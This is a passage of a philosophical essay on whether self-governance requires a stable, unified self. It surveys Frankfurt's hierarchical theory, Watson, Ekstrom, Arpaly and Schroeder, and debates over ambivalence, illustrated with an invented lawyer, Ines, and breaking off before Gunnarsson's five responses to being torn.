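# Does self-governance require a stable, unified self?

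## What self-governance is, and two ways a person can be unified

Self-governance is directing one's conduct from one's own standpoint. Philosophers usually call it personal autonomy, by analogy with political autonomy. A region that claims autonomy claims that nobody outside it may rule it, and a person who claims autonomy over part of her life claims much the same. Immanuel Kant used the word in a narrower, moral sense, in which the will gives itself a law that any rational being could accept. Personal autonomy is less demanding, since it covers decisions with little moral content, such as which career to enter, and a person can have it while behaving badly.

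The current debate goes back to the 1970s, when the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin tried to work out which decisions deserve protection from other people's interference. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, they answered that a decision deserves protection when it comes from the person's own values and commitments. This raises the question of unity, because people's values conflict and change. If a decision is a person's own because it comes from her values, she seems to need a coherent set of them, and perhaps to keep it for a while.

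"Autonomy" has several uses that are easy to confuse. Joel Feinberg counted at least four, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003): a capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights. The puzzles about unity concern the actual condition and the ideal. A person can also govern herself in general but fail to in one part of her life, as some addicted smokers do.

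### The governor and the governed

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Personal Autonomy* (2002) builds its central puzzle on the fact that ordinary government involves two parties, while a person is only one. If an army dictates which laws a president signs, it is clear what has gone wrong, because the army and the president are separate decision-makers with separate points of view. A single person has no such division. She must initiate her own actions, and when she makes up her mind, she treats her own decision as the one that counts. Even if she decides to do whatever her sister tells her, that is her decision. So it is hard to see how one of her own motives could overpower her.

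A person may take a drug while wishing that she could resist the craving, and it seems natural to say that the craving moves her in spite of herself. If that is right, some of her motives represent her own standpoint and others do not, although all of them are hers in the sense that they occur in her. A theory of self-governance has to distinguish these two kinds of motive without supposing that there is a second person inside her.

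Accounts of self-governance usually rely on the idea of a standpoint, the attitudes that settle where a person stands on a practical question. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, takes the idea from Frankfurt, who wrote of "where (if anywhere) the person himself stands." For Bratman, a standpoint must guide what the person chooses and be coherent enough to amount to a clear position on the matter at hand. This view has the advantage of not positing an inner manager behind the standpoint, whose own self-governance would also need explaining.

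Frankfurt's "if anywhere" allows that a person whose attitudes conflict badly enough may not stand anywhere on some question. In *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, Brunero reads Bratman as holding that having a place where one stands is a constitutive element of self-governance, just as having a king is part of being a monarchy. Brunero objects to Bratman's further use of this idea to explain why people have reason to keep their intentions consistent. But if the idea itself is correct, self-governance involves a little unity by definition, and the argument is about how much and what kind.

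Getting oneself to do the right thing is different from governing oneself. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he cannot steer towards the sirens, which Bratman counts as successful self-management. But while the sirens sing, the rope determines what Ulysses does and his standpoint plays no role, so he is not governing himself.

### Ines at 22, 27 and 32

An invented example helps distinguish different kinds of change. At 22, Ines loves late nights, believes that prison deters crime and is committed to becoming a prosecutor. At 27, she is torn between prosecuting and defending, and disowns neither attraction. At 32, she dislikes late nights, no longer believes that prison deters crime and works as a public defender, representing people who can't afford a lawyer.

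Her case is ordinary. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) points out that nearly everyone values different things at different ages, and gives the example of someone who once prized a life of action and now prefers intellectual pursuits.

Ines's love of late nights is a taste, a liking she can have without thinking anyone has reason to share or keep it. Her view about prison is a belief about how the world is, which evidence can show to be false. Her resolve to prosecute is a commitment, a settled intention, policy or attachment that she treats as constraining her later choices. To carry it out she needs a plan, which is an intention for the future that starts out partial and has layers. She can settle on a law degree now, choose her courses later, and let the plan limit what she deliberates about in the meantime.

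Values are harder to define. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, starts from Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing something for its own sake. On that account, a person believes that the thing is good, is open to a range of emotions about it and experiences them as fitting, and treats considerations about it as reasons for action. Kubala argues that the belief is unnecessary. Rafael, for example, thinks professional sport is a waste of time. While living in Munich during a football tournament, he finds himself watching matches in pubs and feeling real disappointment when Germany loses, and none of this embarrasses him. He still says no when someone asks whether football is a worthy pursuit, but on Kubala's view he values it.

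A value, then, is something a person cares about and treats as a reason in deciding what to do, whether or not she would defend it in argument. The line between values and tastes is blurred, and Kubala's other example, a trashy television show that someone would be sad to lose, is a borderline case. Rafael's case implies that a person's values can change before her opinions about them do, so other people may notice the change before she does.

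The facts about Ines don't settle whether her values changed. Perhaps she cared most about protecting people from harm at both ages, and changed only her belief about how a lawyer can best do that. Or perhaps she came to care about something new, such as the dignity of the accused. Only the second is a value change, meaning a lasting change in what a person cares about. The two can look the same from the outside, since either would lead her to work as a defence lawyer.

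### Unity at a time and unity over time

Synchronic unity is the fit among a person's attitudes at one time. Diachronic unity is the fit or connection among her attitudes and actions at different times. Each can exist without the other. Ines may have no inner conflict at 22 and none at 32, yet have changed her mind in between about the main thing in her working life. Someone else might spend forty years torn between the same two careers, with attitudes that are very stable but badly divided.

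Fit and connection are also different requirements. Ines's attitudes at 32 fit poorly with those she had at 22, but they may still connect if she could have given a reason for each change at the time. She therefore counts as less unified under a theory that requires fit over the years than under one that requires connection.

Bratman thinks that governing oneself over time takes self-governance at each relevant moment, plus plans that tie those moments together. *On self-governance over time* (2021) accepts that self-governance at a single time can help to ground principles of rationality, such as the principle that one should intend the means to one's ends. But, against Bratman, it questions whether any notion of self-governance over time can help to ground principles of stability in a similar way. The case for diachronic unity therefore needs an argument separate from the case for synchronic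 unity.

Both kinds of unity are practical, and neither is the same as personal identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Personal Identity* distinguishes whether an earlier and a later being are numerically identical (one thing, not two) from whether someone is still the same sort of person. Everyday speech mixes up these questions. If a woman's character changes dramatically, her friends may say that she has become a different person, but the remark makes sense only if she existed both before and after the change. Likewise, Ines's old classmates may not recognise her in the public defender, but she is still the woman they knew.

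A person can also lose her unity as an agent without ceasing to exist. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard mentions a man whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of his brain. Once, one of his hands shoved at his wife while the other tried to hug her. Some philosophers would count two people in such a case. Korsgaard thinks that such patients would not feel like two people, and in daily life they behave as one. But in that moment, there was no single answer to what he was doing.

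Korsgaard would keep self-governance and personal identity fairly close together. She is replying to Derek Parfit, who had argued that no deep fact makes someone identical to the person who will later occupy her body. Korsgaard answers that, whatever the metaphysics, people have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent, because they have one body to act with and most of what they care about takes years. She allows for great change, writing that "You are not a different person just because you are very different," provided the changes come from the person's own actions or from reactions for which she is responsible. If wholly external forces cause the changes, Korsgaard thinks the continuity that matters is gone. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, keeps the topics further apart. He holds that a theory of self-governance over time has to explain what makes an extended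 action a single performance, and that it need not involve personal identity. Although they disagree about the role of identity, neither needs to settle its metaphysics first.

### What "requires" can mean

The claim that self-governance requires a unified self could mean at least three things, which differ greatly in strength. It could mean that a person needs unity to act at all, and that without it her body moves but no one is acting. It could mean that she needs a certain degree of unity to govern herself, though she can act with less. Or it could mean that unity is an ideal people meet by degrees, so that a more unified person governs herself more fully, but a person can govern herself without being completely unified.

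Weakness of will shows how these readings differ. Suppose a man judges that he ought to go home but stays for another drink. He plainly acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy argues that he also governs himself in a minimal sense, because he authorises what he does and is accountable for it, although less thoroughly than someone who follows her own judgment. His disunity therefore makes him less self-governing only on the third reading.

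The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy in moral and political philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy, the status of being responsible and able to speak for oneself, from ideal autonomy, which few people or none may reach. Any plausible account of basic autonomy must include most adults who are free of debilitating illness and oppression, because this status affects whether they are responsible for what they do and whether others may overrule them for their own good. A threshold for basic autonomy that required the same values from age 22 to 32 would exclude nearly everybody. Lifelong stability can therefore be at most an ideal, and a believable threshold has to be much lower.

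The threshold for self-governance is hard to keep separate from the condition for acting at all. On some theories, an addict who does not want her addiction fails to govern herself because she is a bystander to her own motives. But a bystander does not act, so this description puts her in the same class as a person with Tourette's syndrome whose outbursts are involuntary. The personal autonomy entry raises the objection that these theories were meant to explain how someone can act without governing herself, but instead imply that she does not act.

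### Which theories build unity in

That entry sorts theories of autonomy into four overlapping families. Coherence theories hold that a person governs an action when her motive is in harmony with the mental state that represents her point of view. That state might be a desire about her desires, a value judgment, a plan or a lasting care. Reasons-responsive theories require that her motives, or the processes behind them, respond to a wide enough range of the reasons there actually are. Theories of responsiveness to reasoning require instead that she be able to assess her motives in light of her other beliefs and desires, and to adjust them. Incompatibilists hold that nobody governs herself if events beyond her control determine her motives.

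Only the coherence family includes unity in its definition of self-governance. All theories in this family require harmony at the time of action, and those that appeal to plans, cares or character also require some continuity. A theory of responsiveness to reasoning requires a person's attitudes to be connected enough for one to bear on another, but it tends to emphasize the ability to change. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* likewise describes autonomous agents as able to modify their values if they see reason to. Reasons-responsiveness may even require a break with the past if the past was a mistake. Incompatibilism concerns where motives come from, so a perfectly unified person could fail to meet its conditions.

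The personal autonomy entry gives reasons to doubt that coherence is either sufficient or necessary for minimal self-government. Brainwashing could leave someone in complete harmony with herself, and a person can abandon a plan or act out of character on her own authority. These are good objections to treating coherence as a threshold for self-government, but much weaker objections to treating it as an ideal.

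Ines's three changes differ in how they affect her self-governance. It is hard to find a theory on which losing her taste for late nights reduces it. Whether losing her belief about prison does so depends on how she lost it. If she read the research and found it unconvincing, she was governing herself when she dropped the belief, and clinging to it would have been the lapse. If she dropped it because her new friends sneered at it, a reasons-responsive theorist has grounds for concern. Her move from prosecution to defence could count as a loss only on theories that include continuity of plans or character in self-governance, and even then it is probably a loss of degree. In the year when she was 27, she still acted and got through each day's decisions, but she may have had no settled position on the question that mattered most to her. Whether she governed herself that year depends on what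 makes one of her conflicting motives, rather than the other, represent her own view.

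## How some motives come to speak for the person

Frankfurt first proposed, in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, that a motive represents a person when she wants it to be the one that moves her. Other animals also have desires and make choices, but Frankfurt thought that people are unusual in having desires about their desires. He tried to use these to explain the difference between a craving that merely occurs in someone and a motive that is her own.

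### Desires about desires

Course notes from Pomona College set out Frankfurt's definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A person's will is whichever first-order desire moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will. In Frankfurt's example, a doctor wants to have his addicted patients' craving so that he knows what it feels like, but he doesn't want it to lead him to take the drug. He has a second-order desire without the matching volition.

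Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a "wanton." Animals, young children, and some adults are wantons. A wanton can reason well about how to get what he wants, and his desires can conflict, but he doesn't care which of them moves him to act.

An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the second desire. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that he was moved by "a force other than his own." Frankfurt later compared such motives to movements of the body, in a passage that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon quotes. A spasm in my arm is an event in my history and nobody else's, but it isn't something I do. Frankfurt thought the same was true of some events in the mind.

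A willing addict has the same craving but is delighted with it. Frankfurt denies that this man's will is free, because he would crave the drug whatever he wanted to want. Yet he takes it "freely and of his own free will," because he wants the craving to be what moves him. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that the two cases separate control from self-expression, since neither addict controls what he does but only the willing addict's action expresses his self.

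Under the hierarchical theory, self-governance is a matter of unity, so a person governs herself if her levels of desire fit together, whether or not she could have changed any of them. One awkward consequence is that an unwilling addict can become self-governing either by getting rid of his craving or by no longer minding it.

### Why a higher desire should have more authority

*Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) raises the question of whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order volitions. The unwilling addict's wish that his desire to abstain should prevail is itself a desire, and he might not care whether that wish is fulfilled, or might even want it not to be. Watson argued that adding it to the conflict only increases "the number of contenders." If it needs the backing of a third-order desire, that desire will need a fourth, and so on without end.

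People do stop somewhere in the series, so its length is a less serious problem than explaining why the desire at which they stop should speak for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls one version of this difficulty the Ab Initio Problem. If nothing endorses the attitude at the top, a person's self-governance seems to start from something she doesn't govern.

Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He wrote in 1971 that when a person identifies "decisively" with a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson objected that the stopping point is arbitrary if being decisive just means refusing to go up another level. And if the commitment itself confers the authority, the higher orders are unnecessary, because a person can commit herself directly to a course of action. Watson thought people usually do this.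 They ask what is worth doing, and their answer leads them to want the corresponding desire to win. When Ines was choosing a career, she presumably thought more about courtrooms and prisons than about her own desires.

In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt tried to show that stopping need not be arbitrary. He now said that a commitment is decisive if the person makes it without reservation and sees no reason to go on deliberating. He compared this to checking a sum, an example discussed in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Someone who has added up a column of figures could check her answer, then check that check, and so on forever. She stops when she is confident that another check would give the same result, though she may be wrong, as may anyone who finishes deliberating.

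The comparison works less well than it first seems, because a sum has a correct answer that further checks would help her find, while it isn't obvious what further checks on a desire would test. If they would test whether the desire is worth acting on, then her judgments of worth have the authority, as Watson thought. If they would test nothing, her confidence is only a feeling that the question is settled, and a person can have that feeling when it isn't.

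Frankfurt revised his account again in *The Faintest Passion* (1992), replacing the decision with satisfaction, the absence of any tendency to change one's attitudes. Satisfaction stops the regress because each step needed a new endorsing attitude, whereas satisfaction is a condition of the person's whole mind and not another attitude that could need endorsing. It also allows for some inner opposition. An addict can go on craving a drug and yet have no inclination to alter his resolve to abstain. But he can't become satisfied just by deciding to be.

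Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, concludes that both repairs stop the regress but fall short as an account of what makes someone a person. Satisfaction has a related weakness as an account of authority, because the lack of any tendency to change can have bad causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists depression and fatigue among the conditions that can deprive people of autonomy, and both can leave someone with no wish to be different. Frankfurt requires that the absence of this wish come from the person's understanding of her own condition. This rules out someone who has never thought about the matter, but it less clearly rules out a depressed man who understands his situation well and lacks the energy to want a different one.

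### Judgments, coherent preferences and the whole self

Watson proposes that a person's standpoint consists of her judgments about what is worth doing. He holds that valuing and desiring have different sources. For example, a mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath. She gives the idea no value at all, not even a small value that her love for the child outweighs. In more ordinary cases, a person values what she desires, but desires it more strongly than she values it.

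Watson therefore distinguishes two systems. The valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with a person's factual beliefs, leads her to conclude what she should do, all things considered. The motivational system is whatever moves her to act. She is a free agent to the extent that the two coincide. Her values are the principles and ends that she would put forward in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment." This definition excludes opinions that last only as long as a craving does, and some attitudes left over from upbringing, such as an aversion to divorce in someone who sees no justification for staying married.

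Watson can reply to the regress that a person can disown any of her values, but only from the standpoint of other values that she keeps. If she disowned them all, she would have no standpoint left. This explains authority better than decisiveness does, but it shows only that a person must have some evaluations to have a standpoint. Watson also needs to show that these evaluations outrank everything else in the person. On his view, Rafael, who is crushed when Germany loses but denies that football is a worthy pursuit, would have to treat his attachment as no part of his standpoint. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, Watson later conceded that a person can act freely on something that she doesn't value as best.

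Laura Ekstrom's theory, set out in *A coherence theory of autonomy* (1993), has no top level. It adapts an idea from coherence theorists of knowledge, who hold that a belief is justified by its fit with other beliefs and needs no foundation. Whittingham summarises the theory in *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*. A self is made up of acceptances, which are beliefs, and preferences, which resemble Frankfurt's second-order volitions except that the person has formed them in the search for what is good. A preference is "authorised" if it coheres with her other preferences and acceptances, and she acts autonomously when she acts on an authorised preference.

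At 32, for example, Ines wants to take on a case she will probably lose. This preference fits with her wish to defend people who can't pay and her belief that trials restrain the police. She may also think it would be good to earn a large salary at a commercial firm, but that preference fits with little else in her life, so it has less claim to speak for her. Ekstrom treats the coherent core of a person's preferences and beliefs as her true self because its parts support one another and so tend to last, she is most ready to defend them, and she can act on them without inner conflict.

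But an attitude can matter a great deal to someone without fitting in with their other attitudes. Suppose Ines loves a brother whose way of life she finds indefensible. Her love supports none of her projects and clashes with several of her opinions. It would be strange to conclude that this love is less her own than her views on legal aid.

The view in *Praise, blame and the whole self* (Arpaly and Schroeder 1999) accommodates attachments like this more easily. Its main example is Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has absorbed the morality of a slaveholding town and believes he is helping to steal someone's property. He decides to turn Jim in. But when men hunting for runaways question him, he lies to protect Jim, and afterwards he thinks he has done wrong.

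Philosophers call acting against one's better judgment akrasia, or weakness of will. Huck's case is "inverse akrasia," because the act is right and the judgment is mistaken. If only Huck's considered judgments represented him, his kindness to Jim would be something that came over him, and he would deserve no credit for it. Most readers think he deserves a lot of credit. Arpaly and Schroeder explain this by arguing that people deserve more credit for an act when the motives behind it are better integrated into their whole personality. Motives are well integrated when they run deep and conflict little with the rest of the personality. Huck's concern for Jim may well go deeper than the principles he picked up in town.

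Arpaly later took the argument further in a passage from her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, quoted in *Rational Akrasia* (2009). She argues that a person is sometimes more rational when she acts against her best judgment, because the judgment can itself be the irrational part of her. If so, a conclusion isn't especially representative of a person merely because she reached it by deliberating. Arpaly and Schroeder reject the idea of a "real self," but *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* points out that they are clearly targeting the view that the real self is what a person endorses on reflection. They can still allow that some motives reveal more about a person than others.

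However, Arpaly and Schroeder are writing about praise and blame, and an act can reveal what someone is like even if he didn't govern himself in doing it. Metapsychology's review of *Unprincipled Virtue* imagines Huck protesting that he doesn't even want to be nice to Jim and just can't help it. Huck's case is strong evidence that something other than judgment can represent a person, but much weaker evidence that he was governing himself as fully as he might have. If he had concluded that slavery was wrong, he would have told the same lie and believed he was right to tell it.

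### Harmony without self-governance

A brainwashed person can meet the conditions of all these theories. Suppose a cult captures Ines and, over some months, gives her a devotion to its leader. She now wants to obey him and wants this desire to move her. In her calmest moments she judges that a life of obedience is the best life there is. The cult has also given her beliefs and preferences that support this judgment, and she has no tendency to change any of them. If the cult is thorough enough, her devotion is also deep and conflicts with nothing else in her, yet the cult still seems to be governing her.

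Requiring that a person also respond to reasons doesn't obviously help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that someone could manipulate a person's brain so that each of her endorsements was highly responsive to reasons. Frankfurt accepted this result. On his view, the cause of a person's desires doesn't matter, only whether she identifies with them. This has some plausibility, since nobody chooses the influences that first form her. But few people would be reassured to learn that a kidnapped friend now fully accepted her kidnappers' plans. Many philosophers respond by adding a condition on how a person came to have her attitudes. Ekstrom also requires more than coherence, though for a different reason. In her dissertation, *Freedom, Coherence, and the Self* (1993), she holds that people act freely only if the past and the laws of nature leave more than one future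 open.

If the brainwashing case succeeds, harmony is not sufficient for self-governance. It could still be necessary, so the case doesn't refute any of the three readings of "requires" (unity as a condition of acting at all, as a threshold for self-governance, or as an ideal). But the ideal has to change, because Ines's attitudes became more unified while she became less self-governing. She had the usual doubts about her job before her capture and none afterwards. A gain in harmony can therefore count as a gain in self-governance only if the person came by it in an acceptable way.

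### Self-governance without harmony

Weakness of will and acting out of character challenge the claim that harmony is necessary, and the four theories handle them differently. When a man stays for another drink against his own judgment, Watson's original theory implies that the desire to stay doesn't speak for him. On Frankfurt's theory it may, because he may be content to act on that desire even though he thinks staying is the worse choice.

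The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more serious case. A woman concludes that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption, but she can't recognise herself in that action or identify with the desire to do it. If she keeps the child, she acts against her own judgment, but it seems wrong to conclude that she must also have acted against herself.

A frugal woman might hear a stranger's troubles and give him a month's pay. Frankfurt can easily count the gift as hers if she wants to be moved by this generous impulse, and Watson can if she judges the gift worth making. It is harder to count the gift as hers on Ekstrom's theory, because the new preference may fit badly with the rest of her character. Arpaly and Schroeder would presumably give her less credit than they would give a habitually generous person. Yet the gift seems as much her own decision as any of her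 careful purchases.

These cases suggest that none of the four kinds of harmony is necessary for acting at all, or for governing oneself in the minimal sense. The drinker, the mother and the donor all act, and they all authorise what they do. If there is a threshold, it must be very low, perhaps only that a person is not a bystander to her own behaviour.

It is difficult to build a theory of why some motives speak for the person and others don't. One proposal discussed in the encyclopedia is that some attitude marks the difference because nobody can be alienated from it. The only plausible candidate seems to be the desire to govern oneself. But if that desire lies behind everything a person does, it is also present when she fails to govern herself, so it can't distinguish self-governance from its failure. Whittingham concludes that theorists should stop looking for a privileged part of the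 mind. She argues instead that autonomy comes in degrees and depends on how richly and broadly the person views her situation when she decides.

The ideal is more plausible, at least when it concerns agreement between a person's actions and judgment. The drinker would govern himself more fully if he either went home or came to think that staying was fine. But agreement with one's established character is a doubtful ideal. If the donor now thinks her frugality had turned into meanness, she would not have governed herself any better by keeping the money.

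### What present harmony leaves open

On all four theories, how unified a person is depends on how well her attitudes fit together when she acts. But someone could wake up every morning with a new and perfectly harmonious outlook. On Monday she might be wholeheartedly committed to law, on Tuesday to the cello, and on Wednesday she might see no reason to care about either. Each day she is satisfied with her desires and acts on her best judgment, and her preferences support one another. She would never finish anything that took more than a day, yet Frankfurt, Watson and Ekstrom would have to count her as governing herself every day.

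Watson includes long-term aims among a person's values, but someone can hold an aim about the next thirty years for only an afternoon. Ekstrom expects coherent attitudes to last because they support one another. That is a prediction about most people, and the woman whose outlook changes daily is an exception. Arpaly and Schroeder could object that an attitude acquired overnight can't be deep, but then they would have to explain depth partly by how long an attitude lasts, or by how it would hold up under pressure.

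Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, use stability to test whether a belief or desire is a person's own. They imagine a mother who is equally confident that the Sydney Swans are the strongest team in Australian Rules football and that her son is a responsible supermarket employee. A few bad results would change her mind about the Swans, but almost nothing would change it about her son. Only the belief about her son is her own in their sense, because its stability makes it characteristic of her. They apply the same test to desires, so an alcoholic's desire to drink can be a central part of who she is even though she sincerely wishes it had no effect on her.

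This captures something the hierarchical theory misses, since people often recognise themselves in traits they dislike. But Sayre-McCord and Smith distinguish it from autonomy. The mother's belief is stable because she clings to it whatever the evidence, and an addiction can also be very stable. An attitude can therefore last for decades without helping a person govern herself.

Frankfurt later put more weight on what a person cares about and loves. Jech (2009), in *Wholehearted Love*, reads these ideas as an attempt to explain unified patterns of conduct over time, not just single actions. Bratman instead gives the central role to policies about which desires to treat as reasons, which help organise a life over the years. On both views, the connection between a person's actions over time depends on more than harmony among their motives at one moment.

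The theories of present harmony can account for Ines's standpoint at 22 and at 32, but they don't explain how she got from one to the other. At 27, when she was torn between the two careers, she may not have had a single standpoint by their criteria. Watson allowed that a person's standpoint can contain conflicts she can't resolve, but he suspected that someone divided deeply enough no longer has a standpoint.

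## Whether ambivalence undermines agency

Suppose Ines has two job offers, one from a prosecutor's office and one from a public defender's. She wants to stand up for victims of crime and also for people the state is trying to lock up. Whenever she asks herself which wish is really hers, she answers that both are.

In *The Faintest Passion*, Frankfurt called ambivalence "a disease of the will" and its opposite, wholeheartedness, the will's health. When a wholehearted person's desires conflict, she is fully on one side. The contrary desire may persist, but she has no doubt about which she wants to win.

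Frankfurt (2004), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, traced ambivalence to people's capacity to have desires about their desires. Someone who can step back and look at her own motives can also be unsure what to make of them. He didn't think ambivalence was rare, and he thought only its extreme forms were unusual enough to call pathological. But he did think that ambivalence impairs a person's autonomy, and he had several reasons, some much better than others.

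### Ambivalence and its neighbours

Most conflicts of desire aren't ambivalence. Swindell (2010), in *Ambivalence*, gives the example of someone who wants both a steak and a vegetarian meal. On Frankfurt's account, she is ambivalent only if she is also divided about whether she wants her desire for pleasure or her desire for health to move her to act. An unwilling addict isn't ambivalent, because he has sided against his craving.

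Wanting two things that one can't have together is also not enough for ambivalence. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* gives the example of someone with a single dollar who wants both a chicken burger and a cheeseburger, a conflict that a second dollar would end. Frankfurt required the conflict to be inherent, not a product of circumstances. Gunnarsson's *In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation* (2014) explains an inherent conflict as one in which the first course of action promotes certain values and the second undermines their promotion.

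This condition can be applied too strictly. Feldman and Hazlett point out that a smoker who is torn about smoking wants, at bottom, the pleasure without the illness, and it is only a contingent fact that cigarettes don't offer that. If the conflict had to lie among a person's deepest desires, hardly anyone would count as ambivalent. Ines meets a reasonable version of the condition. She wants a violent man to face the consequences of what he did, and she also wants to shield him from the worst of them. More money or time wouldn't reconcile these desires.

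Ines would be uncertain, not ambivalent, if her hesitation depended only on whether prison deters crime, since a good enough study could then end it. She is ambivalent if she would still be drawn to both jobs once she knew the facts. Indecision differs from both, because a person can put off a choice out of laziness or because she thinks the options are equally good. Gunnarsson notes that a judgment of equality is itself a definite result. Someone who reaches it can toss a coin. An ambivalent person can't conclude either that one option is better or that they are equal.

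Mixed feelings are a poor guide to ambivalence. A father can be happy and sad at his daughter's wedding without wanting to stop it. Swindell argues that ambivalence is a structure of the will that typically, though not always, comes with a feeling of being torn. If that feeling defined ambivalence, it would be hard to tell ambivalence from temptation or regret, which can feel much the same. Indifference is easier to distinguish. When a woman asks Meursault, the narrator of Albert Camus's novel *The Stranger*, whether he loves her, he says that the question means nothing but that he doesn't think so. He has desires but, unlike Ines, he doesn't care which of them moves him.

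### Accepting a desire and choosing to act on it

Swindell's main complaint is that Frankfurt fails to distinguish two things a person can do with a desire. She can identify with it, which means accepting it as one of her motives and giving it some place in her priorities, even a low one. Or she can will it, which in Swindell's narrower sense means choosing it, from the desires she accepts, as the one to act on now. Frankfurt sometimes describes ambivalence as a failure to decide whether one is for or against a desire. At other times he advises the ambivalent person to stop trying to have things both ways and to find "some coherent order," which suggests that she has accepted her desires but can't rank them.

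Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play, illustrates the difference. He must either sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia or fail his troops. He doesn't doubt that he loves both, but he can't decide which love to act on. Ines is in the same position, with less at stake. A law student who suspected that his ambition was really his father's would have the other problem. Advice about setting priorities would be useless to him until he had settled whether the ambition was his.

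Swindell also distinguishes two degrees of ambivalence. In paralysing ambivalence, the person forms no will at all. In residual ambivalence, she decides but still feels the pull of the option she rejected. Swindell's example of residual ambivalence is an engaged man with a young daughter who comes to feel a call to the priesthood. After much turmoil, he chooses his family. He starts couples therapy and turns his thoughts elsewhere when tempted to look at a website for priests, but driving past a church still stirs him. If he ran off to become a priest, Swindell would call him weak-willed, even though he would be acting on a desire he accepts as his own.

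Gunnarsson thinks this man is, strictly speaking, no longer ambivalent, because he has reached a verdict. This is partly a dispute about the word "ambivalent", but it affects how much a defence of ambivalence can prove. The engaged man isn't wholehearted by Frankfurt's standard, since he has never disowned his wish to be a priest. Yet he knows what he is going to do, he decided it himself, and he takes sensible steps to carry it out. He seems to lack nothing that self-governance requires. If ambivalence does serious damage, it is more likely to do so in people who can't reach a verdict.

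### Whether an ambivalent person can act

Frankfurt's most practical worry was that ambivalence stops people from getting anything done. In passages that Feldman and Hazlett quote, he wrote that an ambivalent person's will "lacks effective guiding authority" and that inner conflict makes people ineffective by moving them in contrary directions at once.

Ambivalence does sometimes keep a person from making a choice. Swindell describes Mr. X, a youthful 70-year-old whom a car crash left paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator. He had to decide whether to go on living like this or have his doctors withdraw the ventilator and let him die. His family, his physicians and an ethicist talked with him over several weeks, and he still didn't know what he wanted. Until such a patient decides, he stays on the ventilator without having chosen to.

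Feldman and Hazlett reply that ambivalent people can choose rationally. Their example is John, who grew up in an Inuit community in Canada and loves its traditions, including the annual whale hunt. At college he came to care just as deeply about animals. When he returns one summer around the time of the hunt, he wants to take part and also wants not to. He will have to do one or the other, and he can weigh the pros and cons and act accordingly, even though he won't be acting from a coherent will.

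They concede that John's action will then resemble that of one of Frankfurt's wantons. This does not weaken their argument, because they are asking whether ambivalence makes a person's life go worse, and they see no reason why acting without a coherent will should do that. The concession is much more damaging if the question is whether John governs himself. But it also seems mistaken. Unlike a wanton, who has no stake in the outcome of his inner conflicts, John has a stake in both sides of his, so whichever way he decides, his decision comes from things he cares about.

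Coates's *In Praise of Ambivalence* (2022) likewise denies that ambivalence prevents people from resolving what to do. Coates is responding to philosophers he calls Unificationists, including Plato, Augustine, Frankfurt and Korsgaard, who treat ambivalence as a failure of well-functioning agency.

How much ambivalence interferes with action therefore depends on the case. If Ines lets both offers lapse because she can't bear to choose, she loses control over a large part of her life, though she still decides where to live and whom to see. If she accepts one while still feeling drawn to the other, she loses very little. Delay may even help her if she can find a temporary post that keeps both careers open. A woman who can't decide whether to leave a violent partner is much worse off, because she remains with him while she is undecided.

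### Whether she must act against herself

An ambivalent person may seem to defeat herself even when she acts. Frankfurt held that ambivalence guarantees self-betrayal, because when two parts of a person's will oppose each other, she "cannot avoid acting against" herself, whichever part she follows. He thought Agamemnon's choice destroyed him in this way. Agamemnon's love for his daughter and his love for his army were both essential to who he was, so when he gave one up, the man he had been no longer existed.

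Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, answers that Agamemnon's tragedy has a famous sequel. He goes home and his wife murders him, and the legend would lose much of its power if the man she killed weren't the man who had sacrificed their daughter. Velleman thinks estrangements and betrayals are what set up sequels. This refutes the claim that the self literally ends. The milder claim that Agamemnon had to act against something he loved still seems true.

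But not every hard choice involves self-betrayal. When Ines turns down the prosecutor's office, she gives up the chance to do some good, as anyone does who picks one career over another. She acts against one of her values only if her work requires her to damage something she cares about, for example by cross-examining a frightened witness she believes. John would be acting directly against one of his, because he would be helping to kill an animal whose life matters to him.

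Wholeheartedness would spare John this, but Feldman and Hazlett argue that it would involve a different betrayal. John thinks that the committed hunters miss the value of the whales' lives and that the committed activists miss the value of his community's traditions. If he became wholehearted either way, he would, by his own judgment, be missing one of these values too. He doesn't even wish that he had never come to care about animals, because wishing that would already be taking a side.

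Gunnarsson takes this line of thought much further. His example comes from the film *Donnie Brasco*, which is based on the memoir of Joseph Pistone, an FBI agent who infiltrated the Mafia under that name. In the film, Brasco begins as a dedicated agent, but over years undercover he becomes close friends with a gangster called Lefty and starts to like the life. Gunnarsson goes beyond the film and imagines that Brasco genuinely wants both lives and can't reach any overall verdict between them. He then sets out five ways to respond to being torn like this. Applied to Ines, they look like this:

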